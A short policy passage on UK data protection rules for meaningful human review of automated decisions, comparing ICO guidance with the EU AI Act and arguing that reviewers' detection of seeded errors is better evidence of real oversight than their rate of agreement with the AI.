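UK data protection law has special safeguards for significant decisions about people that lack meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated.

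The UK guidance comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence of judgment, but organisations don't have to show that reviewers catch errors. Reviewers' results on seeded errors would be much better evidence of meaningful involvement than a lower rate of agreement with the AI, which staff could produce by overriding it at random.

These oversight rules do not cover most people who rate chatbot answers or label data, because they are not deciding anything about a particular person. The AI Act does cover labelling when the labels train a high-risk system, but it treats this as a matter of data quality. A developer who used agreement between annotators as evidence of that quality would have to know whether the annotators had all seen the same suggestions.
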